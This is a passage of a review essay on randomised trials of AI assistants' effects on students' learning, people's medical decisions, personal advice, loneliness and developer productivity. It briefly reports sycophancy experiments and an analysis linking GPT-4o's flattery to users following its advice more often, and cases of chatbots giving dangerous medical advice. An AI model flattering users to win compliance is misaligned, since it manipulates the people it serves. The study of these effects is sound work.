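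Limiting the assistant to hints may help, but the evidence doesn't show that this determines whether students learn. The Middlebury students had ordinary ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes compare their results with those of 13 other randomised experiments. In one, by Fischer and colleagues, an unrestricted AI tutor raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.34 standard deviations, while a restricted version raised them by 0.13, which was not distinguishable from zero. Contractor and Reyes also report that in a coding course, neither a purpose-built tutor nor ChatGPT improved what students learned, though both raised scores on the exercise itself.

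Incentives also differed. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat $150 and told them to finish as fast as possible, which encourages copying even when people know a quiz will follow. The Middlebury students could earn money by remembering what they studied. The Turkish students' exam counted towards their grades, but that incentive did not prevent the loss, probably because the students couldn't tell that they weren't learning.

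The Middlebury effect was also positive on the same day, so the timing of the test can't explain the positive result. The timing does limit what we can conclude from the negative results, because none of those trials measured whether the gap lasted even a week.

A trial's result may depend as much on what the control group did as on what the assistant did. In the three trials with negative results, everyone in the control group was trying to solve the same problems without an assistant, which is good preparation for the test. A student at home without an assistant might give up or watch television, and even a chatbot that gives away answers might teach her more than that. An assistant can also outperform a demanding alternative. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which a purpose-built physics tutor produced larger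 immediate gains than active-learning classes.

The Middlebury result also depends on students studying for the same amount of time with AI as without it. The study session raised the control group's scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and AI access added another 0.27. If learning were proportional to time, which is only a rough assumption, a student with AI would lose the whole benefit of AI access by studying about 21% less (1 − 1.02/1.29).

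Contractor and Reyes warn that many students use AI to save time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study without random assignment, examined millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. So even if AI helps students learn more per hour of study, they could learn less overall because they study for less time.

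### When losing a skill is a fair trade

Some tasks are not worth learning to do unaided. Bastani and colleagues accept that typing reduced the need for handwriting and calculators reduced the need for arithmetic. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues of consultants without technical training, who could do data-science tasks while they had AI but not afterwards. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an "exoskeleton". A consultant who needs one such analysis a year may be right not to spend months learning statistics. The woman with the parking fine may likewise not want to get good at writing appeals.

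For these people, later performance *with* an assistant matters more, and none of the four trials measured it. Researchers could measure it by giving a random half of each group the assistant for the final test. This would show whether people who have practised by hand also get more out of an assistant. If they do, practising by hand would be worthwhile even for someone who will always have one.

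People who see the loss of unaided skill as a harm often argue that other abilities depend on that skill. Liu and colleagues make this argument in response to the comparison with calculators, saying that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine can do both. The argument is strong for schoolchildren but weaker for the adults in their experiments, many of whom may never need algebra again.

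People may also need the skill to check the assistant's work. Bastani and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less, so they could still fly safely when it failed. Today's leading models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023, so students have fewer errors to catch. But programmers now give assistants much larger jobs, and someone who can't debug is unlikely to find a serious fault in code they didn't write.

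A fair trade also requires people to know what they are giving up. A student who copies an answer because she has decided she will never need the method may be choosing sensibly. But the Turkish students with GPT Base didn't realise that they had learned less than the control group.

Losing a skill is easier to call a harm when other people rely on that skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, at several medical centres. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. *Epistemic Transfer* also cites Karny and colleagues, who found that AI helped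 people while they had it, and who detected no loss of skill afterwards.

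## Do people who take an assistant's advice end up better off?

Someone who asks an assistant about a sudden headache usually wants to make the right decision that evening, not to learn medicine. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on medical chatbots, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

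Advice leaves a user better off only if it is right, the user understands it and acts on it, and things then go better than they would have without it. Advice can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

### Ten illnesses on paper

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford randomised trial with 1,298 British adults. Each person read one or two of ten short medical cases, written as though the reader were the patient. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

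One randomly chosen group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, another used Meta's Llama 3, and a third used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service website. Bean and colleagues collected 600 answers from each group. They also gave the cases directly to the models, with no participant involved.

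| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | No detectable difference from people using a model |

The 47% is an estimate. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of the people using models succeeded, their odds were 0.5, so the control group's odds were 0.5 × 1.76 = 0.88. That is a success rate of 0.88 ÷ 1.88, or about 47%.

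The chatbots therefore made people worse at naming what might be wrong and made no detectable difference to where they decided to seek help. In every group, most people chose the wrong level of care, and they tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

Some public statements about the trial went further than this. In an online summary, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off not using chatbots". Payne, a GP, warns in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) that asking a model about symptoms "can be dangerous". Chatbots can give dangerous advice, but the level of care a sick person chooses decides whether they reach a hospital, and chatbot users did no worse on that measure than people using their usual methods. The more worrying result is that the control group was 1.57 times as likely as chatbot users to name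 a serious condition that doctors call a red flag.

### Where the diagnosis got lost

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when working alone, so Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out what had gone wrong when people used them. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. People included one in their final answer less than 34.5% of the time. The rate fell by about 26 percentage points from the models alone to the models in conversation, and by roughly another 34 from the conversations to people's final answers.

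Much of the early loss came from people leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding on the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling Australia's emergency number.

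The later loss occurred because people had difficulty choosing among the model's suggestions. On average, a model mentioned 2.21 conditions in a conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7% were correct. This was only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

Nobody in the trial was ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. A person with a real headache can check whether her neck is stiff when the chatbot asks, while a participant could only reread the text. She also has much more reason to pay attention than a participant who was paid £2.25. But she may be frightened or in pain and describe her symptoms badly.

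Bean and colleagues tried to find such problems without recruiting people, by having GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which cases real people found hard.

An assistant that asks more questions might prevent some of the early loss. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes one designed to draw out missing details. Participants in a 130-person study preferred it to the model it was built from, and rated it more helpful and better tailored to them. That is encouraging, but participants were judging the conversation, and the Oxford trial shows that a plausible conversation can end in the wrong answer.

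### Newer models and medically trained users

The Oxford trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now more than two years old. OpenAI responded that its current models are much better than the one in the trial, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Payne responds in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

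Some tests of newer systems can't answer this question because they don't involve users. In one such test, described in AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and found significant limitations in how it judged the urgency of acute problems.

In one study, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while doctors watched every conversation. The doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients were better off.

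The Oxford percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's assistants, though the problem behind them may persist. More medical knowledge would barely have helped in that trial, because the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when tested without users. To do better, a newer model would have to ask users for the symptoms they left out and make one clear recommendation. Current models may well be better at both, but only a trial with people can show whether that is enough.

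Medically trained users may get more from an assistant because they know which symptoms to report. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did.

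But training doesn't guarantee a benefit. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a pilot trial with teams of students in simulated emergencies, found no gain in speed or accuracy from access to a model. Members of teams with the model talked to each other less and often left decisions to it. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer. Chatbots are much better suited to a written case about a rare disease than to an emergency in which a team has to act together within minutes.

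### Better notes, but no clear change in patients' health

A trial in Kenya measured what happened to patients at 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use AI Consult, a tool that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes, and 51 to work without it. The tool ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026).

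There were good reasons to expect a benefit. An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors, and 75% of clinicians called its effect "substantial". In the new trial, experts reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the notes of officers with the tool more highly. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds that the treatment plan was appropriate were 1.71 times as high.

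The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated that the tool multiplied the odds of failure by 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds were lower. This may be because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the control group. If patients at that clinic were more likely to have a treatment failure whoever saw them, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is therefore the better one. It amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but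 is also consistent with no effect.

The way officers used the tool may have reduced its benefit, as in Oxford. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed only 19.5% of the 1,000 and ignored 23.2%. The experts thought 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow a warning were unjustified.

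The outcome measure also left little room for improvement, because about 98% of the control group's patients had no treatment failure and many common infections clear up within two weeks anyway. Michigan Public describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with prompting her to refer a baby with a suspicious heart sound to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer says she would have missed it without the tool, though this is a guess. If she is right, the tool helped that child greatly, but a count of treatment failures within 14 days might not have included that benefit.

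### When most people follow the advice

Doctors can agree on the answer to a medical case, but questions about a career or a marriage usually have no agreed answer, so researchers have to judge the benefit of advice by what people do and how they feel afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a large trial of this kind in July 2025, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the British population, and had each talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

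The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. Eight groups talked to a model about a problem in their own health, work or relationships, and the model's instructions varied between groups. The ninth, a control group, talked to the same model about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants answered a second set of questions two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. They were slightly more likely to follow it if the model had their personal details (77.7%, compared with 73.6%). People also didn't seem more cautious when more was at stake. They followed over 60% of the advice that an automated grader had classed as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

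But the advice did not improve people's wellbeing any more than a chat about hobbies did. The researchers combined answers about mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into a single score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores. By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Scores of this kind usually have a spread of about 1 between people, so any lasting difference was probably small. Symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened noticeably in about 6% to 8% of people in each group.

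The hobby group shows that the share of people who follow advice can be a misleading measure. In that group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, since GPT-4o makes suggestions even in conversations about hobbies such as gardening. In both groups, people who followed the advice rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better, and their wellbeing scores had improved more. Without the hobby group, these differences would have looked like evidence that personal advice works. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some participants may also have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

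The number of people who follow an assistant's advice is a proxy for the number who benefit from it, and the two can differ widely. Suppose 75 out of 100 people follow the advice, but 55 of them would have done the same thing anyway. The advice changes what the other 20 do. If the change helps ten of them, harms five and makes no difference to five, then only ten of the 75 people who followed the advice are better off because of it.

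Whether people should follow more of an assistant's advice depends on how good the advice is. In Kenya, experts thought the officers should have heeded more of the warnings. But the sycophancy experiments showed that flattering advice also persuades people, and an exploratory analysis by Luettgau and colleagues linked more flattery from GPT-4o to users following its advice more often. A company could therefore raise the rate at which users follow advice by making its assistant either more useful or more flattering.

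The wellbeing result covers only one short conversation with an older model, under a safeguard that replaced potentially harmful replies (0.09% of all replies). A measure of general wellbeing can also miss the benefit of a single piece of advice. A man who asks about a mole and then has it removed early may have gained years of life, while his sleep and mood stay much the same. And everybody in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether either conversation was better than none, or than talking to a friend.

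### Compared with what?

Luettgau and colleagues chose the hobby conversation to separate the effect of discussing a problem from the lift people get from any friendly chat. Tappin points out that the choice of comparison condition matters in all chatbot research because it can change the result. For example, a drug that works better than a placebo may be no better than the existing treatment.

His main example from mental health is Therabot, a chatbot that experts adapted to treat depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Over four weeks, people with access to it improved more than a control group on a waiting list. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarises the trial for doctors and gives it the top evidence rating, "1 (Excellent)".

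That rating is fair if it refers to the random assignment, but it can mislead about the size of the benefit. Tappin notes research suggesting that being on a waiting list can make symptoms worse. People may find it stressful to know that a treatment exists and they can't have it yet, or they may put off looking for other help. Therabot would then look more effective than it would compared with a control group that had never heard of it. Tappin also found that the university's press release and the news coverage suggested Therabot rivals human therapists. The trial can't support that suggestion, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to a therapist.

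For someone who faces months of waiting for a therapist, though, the waiting list is close to the right comparison. Therapists are scarce, and a chatbot that is worse than a therapist may still be much better than no treatment.

Experiments on loneliness and on knowledge have compared chatbots with several alternatives. In one loneliness experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. In two experiments on political knowledge, people answered questions about American crime rates and vaccine safety after using ChatGPT, searching the web or doing no research. The table gives the results as Tappin reports them, along with those of a 2026 review of experiments on beliefs about science.

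| Outcome | What the chatbot was up against | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | YouTube, or sitting alone | Less lonely |
| Loneliness | An anonymous stranger | About the same |
| Beliefs about crime and vaccines | No research | More accurate |
| Beliefs about crime and vaccines | Web search | No detectable difference |
| Beliefs about science | Material written by experts | Mixed, and in some cases less accurate |

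In the loneliness and political-knowledge experiments, the chatbot's effect shrank to nothing as the alternative it was compared with improved. The experiments don't show a chatbot becoming harmful, but the loneliness experiments left out the alternatives most likely to beat it, such as an evening with friends or family. Tappin also thinks the researchers made some poor design choices. A British study with more topics and newer chatbots found the same pattern for political knowledge, which makes that result more secure.

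The science experiments come closer to showing that a chatbot can help in one comparison and harm in another, since people sometimes ended up with less accurate beliefs after using a chatbot than after reading the experts. But those experiments covered different topics and people, so the table can't prove that this would happen with the same chatbot. The Oxford trial has a similar gap. People did worse at naming medical conditions with a chatbot than with their usual methods, but they might still have done better with it than with no help. A trial comparing a chatbot, usual methods and no help could test this.

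### Finding out what people would otherwise do

Tappin concludes that to learn how chatbots affect individuals and society, researchers should compare them with whatever people would have done otherwise. For any group of users, that is a mixture:

average effect = sum over alternatives of (share of people who would choose it × average effect compared with it, among those people)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot is as good for a worried person as searching the web, six points better than doing nothing, and four points worse than talking to a friend.

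| Would search the web | Would talk to a friend | Would do nothing | Average effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% | +1.0 |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | −1.4 |

In the top row, the average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × (−4) + 0.3 × 6 = 1. The same chatbot gives the same advice in both rows, but it does harm on average in the bottom row because more of its users gave up a conversation with a friend.

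Researchers can try to measure these shares directly. Tappin cites records of online activity showing that people click through to source websites less often when an AI summary appears. But such records can't show that someone would otherwise have phoned her sister. Researchers can ask about that in surveys, though people are often wrong about what they would have done. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and brief questions sent to people's phones during the day.

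Even an accurate estimate of the share of users who would choose each alternative would not be enough to measure the benefit, because the people who would choose each one differ. Someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone with his thoughts may have nobody to call. His benefit from a chatbot could be larger or smaller than the benefit measured in people whom researchers told to sit alone for 15 minutes.

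A randomised trial can avoid the calculation by letting the control group choose its own methods. The Oxford researchers told their control group to use whatever methods they normally would. They didn't need to know beforehand how many would use a search engine, because the control group's average already reflected the right mixture of methods. They then asked people what they had used, which is worth doing in any such trial.

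Letting the control group choose freely has its own weaknesses. Participants in the Oxford control group had to answer because they were doing a paid task, but at home some of them would have gone to bed and hoped to feel better. The comparison also doesn't show which alternatives the assistant beats. A trial could assign one group to the assistant, let another do as it likes, and assign further groups to specific alternatives, such as a phone call to a nurse, though each added group makes the trial larger and more expensive.

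### When another comparison is better

Tappin accepts that no comparison is right for every purpose, and some decisions need a different one. A patient who can choose between a therapist and Therabot needs to know how those two compare, not what the average user would have done instead. A developer deciding how much its assistant should agree with people needs to compare two versions of the assistant, as the sycophancy experiments did. A health service with a fixed budget should compare a tool with the best other use of the money. In Kenya, AI Consult's model cost about four cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be good value.

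Safety standards shouldn't depend entirely on what people would otherwise do. If they did, bad advice would be acceptable wherever the alternatives were equally bad. A chatbot that tells someone with bleeding on the brain to lie down in a dark room has failed, even if she would have found the same advice on a website. A doctor's judgement of what she should have been told is a better standard for a regulator to use.

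The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative systems that lead people to take a decision "they would not have otherwise taken", if significant harm results or is likely. As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" means. In persuasion experiments, chatbots have large effects compared with no message and smaller effects compared with a written one. A court could therefore reach different verdicts on the same chatbot depending on whether it assumed that a voter would otherwise have read a leaflet.

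Tappin's comparison is also difficult to use for the question he thinks it suits best, how chatbots affect society. A trial that randomises individuals can show how one person fares with a chatbot while the people around her live as they did before. But if most people adopt chatbots, her alternatives change too. Tappin gives the example of a friend who would once have answered the phone but is now busy with a chatbot. A chatbot might then look helpful to each person who tries it, because the friend is no longer free to talk, even though everyone was less lonely before any of them had one. Researchers could detect this only by comparing whole communities, such as schools or towns, with many chatbot users to those with few.

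## How can an assistant be withheld from people who already rely on it?

Most trials so far gave people an assistant for a task or a few months and compared them with people who did without. Such trials are getting harder to run because, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, fewer and fewer people are new to AI. They add that introducing people to AI can only show its effect on new users. To find out what an assistant does for people who use it every day, researchers have to take it away from some of them or keep it out of some of their work.

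What they learn depends on what they withhold and from whom.

| What chance decides | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Which tasks a person may use AI for | How much does AI change the time or quality of a single job? |
| Which people may use it | How do a person's weeks go with it and without it? |
| Which teams may use it | What changes when colleagues have it too? |
| Who sees one AI feature | What does that feature add to a product people keep using? |
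| Who gets paid to stop | What happens to existing users who will stop for money? |
| Who gets an invitation or discount | What does the assistant do for people whom the offer persuades? |

### Developers who would not go without

In METR's second trial of software developers, which began in August 2025, developers listed their upcoming tasks and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Each developer therefore worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers largely cancelled out, and nobody had to give up AI altogether. METR's early-2025 trial, which found that AI slowed developers down, assigned tasks the same way. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the second trial.

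The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part before took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is distinguishable from zero.

METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the data left out some developers and tasks. More developers than before declined to take part, since they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

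Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three, which cuts the total from 20 hours to 14.4, a saving of 28%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of only 10%. The trial will also underestimate the saving if the developers who refuse to take part are the ones AI helps most.

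Some developers were also less likely to finish a task once they learned they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slower tasks, work without AI would look faster than it was. Developers who used agents often did something unrelated while the agent worked, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

All this makes an underestimate likely but doesn't prove one. Developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help, and in the early-2025 trial their expectations had been badly wrong. If they were still wrong, AI might have helped no more on the missing tasks than on the rest. But a developer who expected AI to cut a task from 20 hours to two would have to be very wrong for it to save no time at all. Some developers also told METR that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how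 many tests they wrote, so the times being compared are not for identical work.

METR believes most developers and tasks were unaffected, which limits the bias. But the missing developers may be the heaviest users of AI, whose results would be most informative.

### Trials that are harder to refuse

METR has listed several ways to replace or repair the design, including shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay. Higher pay should help, because METR had cut it from $150 an hour to $50 and thinks the cut contributed to the refusals, though it thinks the main cause was developers' rising expectations of AI. But developers can more easily postpone the work they want AI for until the trial ends if the trial is short.

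METR could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks. But people who won't do half their work without AI are even less likely to join a trial that might require them to do all of it without AI. Effects would also be harder to detect, because METR could no longer compare each developer's work with and without AI.

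If METR sets the task itself, participants can't keep it out of the study, but the task may not resemble the work they would otherwise be doing. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

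Everyone in the pilot had a capable assistant, so keen users had little reason not to take part. But because the pilot only compared two models, it can't show how much faster people work with either one than without an assistant.

A post called *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes doing without the control group. Researchers would estimate how long each task takes a person without AI, then time people doing it with the latest coding agent. The post's example is writing a basic interpreter for the programming language JavaScript, which it puts at 80 hours by hand. Testing 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost roughly $10,000 for every new model. The 80 hours is a guess, like the ones models made in the transcript studies, but researchers could check such guesses by paying a few engineers to do some of the tasks by hand. They would need to do this only once, because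 the time a task takes without AI doesn't change when a new model comes out.

METR also plans to use surveys, records of how developers use AI, and tests of what agents can do alone. These methods don't require anyone to work without AI, so they can't replace the control group. Survey respondents have to guess their own Y(0), the outcome they would have had without AI. Usage records don't contain Y(0), and the agent tests don't involve a developer.

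An easier fix would be to ask developers to list the tasks they are holding back, with their usual forecasts of how long each would take with and without AI. METR wouldn't learn how long those tasks actually took, but it would know how many there were and how much more developers expected AI to help with them than with the tasks they submitted. That would give some idea of the size of the bias.

### Hiding one part of a product

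Refusal is a much smaller problem if people keep the product and lose only one part of it. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen tried this with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. They recruited 1,065 Americans for a two-week study and had them install a Chrome extension. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every summary before it appeared and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual.

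Over 95% of the people in these two groups either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. People in the two groups also left the study at similar rates. In METR's trial, by contrast, developers knew when they were working without AI and could change what they did as a result.

The extension recorded when Google would have shown a summary, which happened in about 42% of searches. In those searches, people clicked through to other websites an average of 0.38 times when they saw the summary and 0.61 times when they didn't. The summaries cut these clicks by about 38% and raised the share of searches in which people clicked on no outside website from 54% to 72%. In a later account of the research, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8%.

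The extension changed nothing in searches that wouldn't have produced a summary, so those searches serve as a check. Clicks in them were almost the same in both groups, at 0.63 and 0.66.

The summaries' benefit to users is less clear than their effect on websites' traffic. People in both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries divert traffic without measurably improving people's experience of search.

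The survey could have missed a small benefit. The average person in the control group made about 98 searches over the two weeks, of which about 41 would have triggered a summary. If each summary saved ten seconds (an invented figure), they would save about seven minutes in total. Hardly anyone would notice that when answering a survey, though a company with hundreds of millions of users might reasonably care about it. Agarwal and Sen also didn't test whether people found the right answer. Someone who reads a wrong summary and stops searching may be just as satisfied as someone who reads a correct page.

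People can resist being made to use an assistant as well as having one taken away. The extension sent every search by another group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. People in this group rated their experience lower, many left the study, and some installed other extensions to get ordinary search back, so Agarwal and Sen treat the group's results as exploratory.

### Ghost ads and ghost conversations

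Recording the summaries that people would have seen solves a problem that advertisers faced first. If a company randomly makes half of all internet users eligible for an ad, most of them will never see it. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) write in *Ghost Ads* that the share who do can be 3% or less. If the ad makes those people one percentage point more likely to buy, the purchase rates of the two whole groups will differ by only 0.03 points, and the purchases of the other 97% will add a lot of random variation.

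An analyst would prefer to compare the 3% who saw the ad with the 3% of the control group who would have seen it. Advertisers used to identify those people in the control group by buying charity ads to show them instead. The charity ads cost money, and the method stopped working when platforms began to choose an audience for each ad automatically. In Johnson and colleagues' example, a platform that optimizes for clicks would show an ad for designer shoes and an ad for a sea-turtle charity to different kinds of people, so comparing the two groups would no longer be fair.

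A ghost ad is a record that someone in the control group would have seen an ad. When that person opens a page, the platform auctions the ad space without the shoe ad and shows the winner. It also simulates the auction with the shoe ad included, and records a ghost ad if the shoe ad would have won. The analyst can then compare people who saw the shoe ad with people who have a ghost ad in their records.

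On many websites the platform only suggests an ad, which the website can refuse. The platform would see those refusals in the treatment group but not in the control group. Johnson and colleagues therefore simulate the auction for everyone in advance and compare the two groups using everyone the platform predicted would see the ad, whether or not they did. They tested this on ads that an outdoor-sports retailer showed to people who had already looked at its products, and found that the ads raised sales by about 11%.

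In the AI Overviews experiment, hiding the summaries raised clicks by 0.12 per search across all searches, and by 0.24 per search where a summary would have appeared. Both figures measure the same effect, but the first is smaller because it also averages in the searches where nothing changed.

The equivalent for an AI assistant would be easy to build when the assistant acts without being asked. Suppose an email program offers to draft replies to some messages. For a random selection of those messages, the program could record that it would have offered a draft, but show nothing. The researchers would then compare messages with and without an offer, looking at how long people took to reply and how often they had to write again to clear up a misunderstanding. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) describes something close to this at Spotify, which withholds a small random share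 of its recommendations and checks whether people play the music anyway.

Withholding an assistant is much harder when the user starts the conversation. Someone without the assistant never types the question, so there is nothing to record. A company could let people type a question and then tell a random few that the assistant was unavailable, but those users would be annoyed and might take the question to a rival.

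Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) came close to making such a record by hand in a small study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* They asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without chatbots for four working days and to open an online diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. The participants made 200 entries, which was the minimum the researchers had asked for (five per person per day), so the total is probably a poor measure of how often they wanted help. But such entries could show what they wanted help with. If people who kept their assistant also recorded their needs this way before asking it anything, researchers could compare the outcomes of similar needs in the two groups.

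### Two weeks without ChatGPT

To study effects on someone's life as a whole, such as on loneliness or free time, researchers can pay existing users to stop using the assistant altogether, since withholding a single feature or task isn't enough. This design, called a deactivation experiment, comes from social media research, where Allcott and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for a time. Zhao and colleagues cite that work as evidence that staying off social media can increase time spent with other people and improve wellbeing.

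Zhao and colleagues ran their own experiment from May to July 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to go without them for one day. The control group's day without assistants was meant to make the two conditions feel more alike and to keep their dropout rates similar.

A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants. It also checked each participant's ChatGPT account for new conversations, including those held on a phone. Participants answered five surveys over about two weeks, along with short daily questions about their mood, work and contact with other people.

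The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, in standard deviation units.

| Outcome | Difference | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Support from other people | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social life | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

People's emotional state and general wellbeing didn't change significantly either. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that assistants displace small everyday contacts, such as asking a relative for a recipe. In written answers at the end, 7.7% of the 14-day group described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise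 have got from AI.

This is the most direct evidence on whether ordinary use of an assistant affects people's social lives, because the people who stopped using it were chosen at random. But the effect on loneliness is small, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 when calculated from the reported p-value. Zhao and colleagues planned the sample to detect effects of 0.3 or more. They also changed their main method of analysis after registering the plan, though a method closer to the original gave an estimate similar in size and direction.

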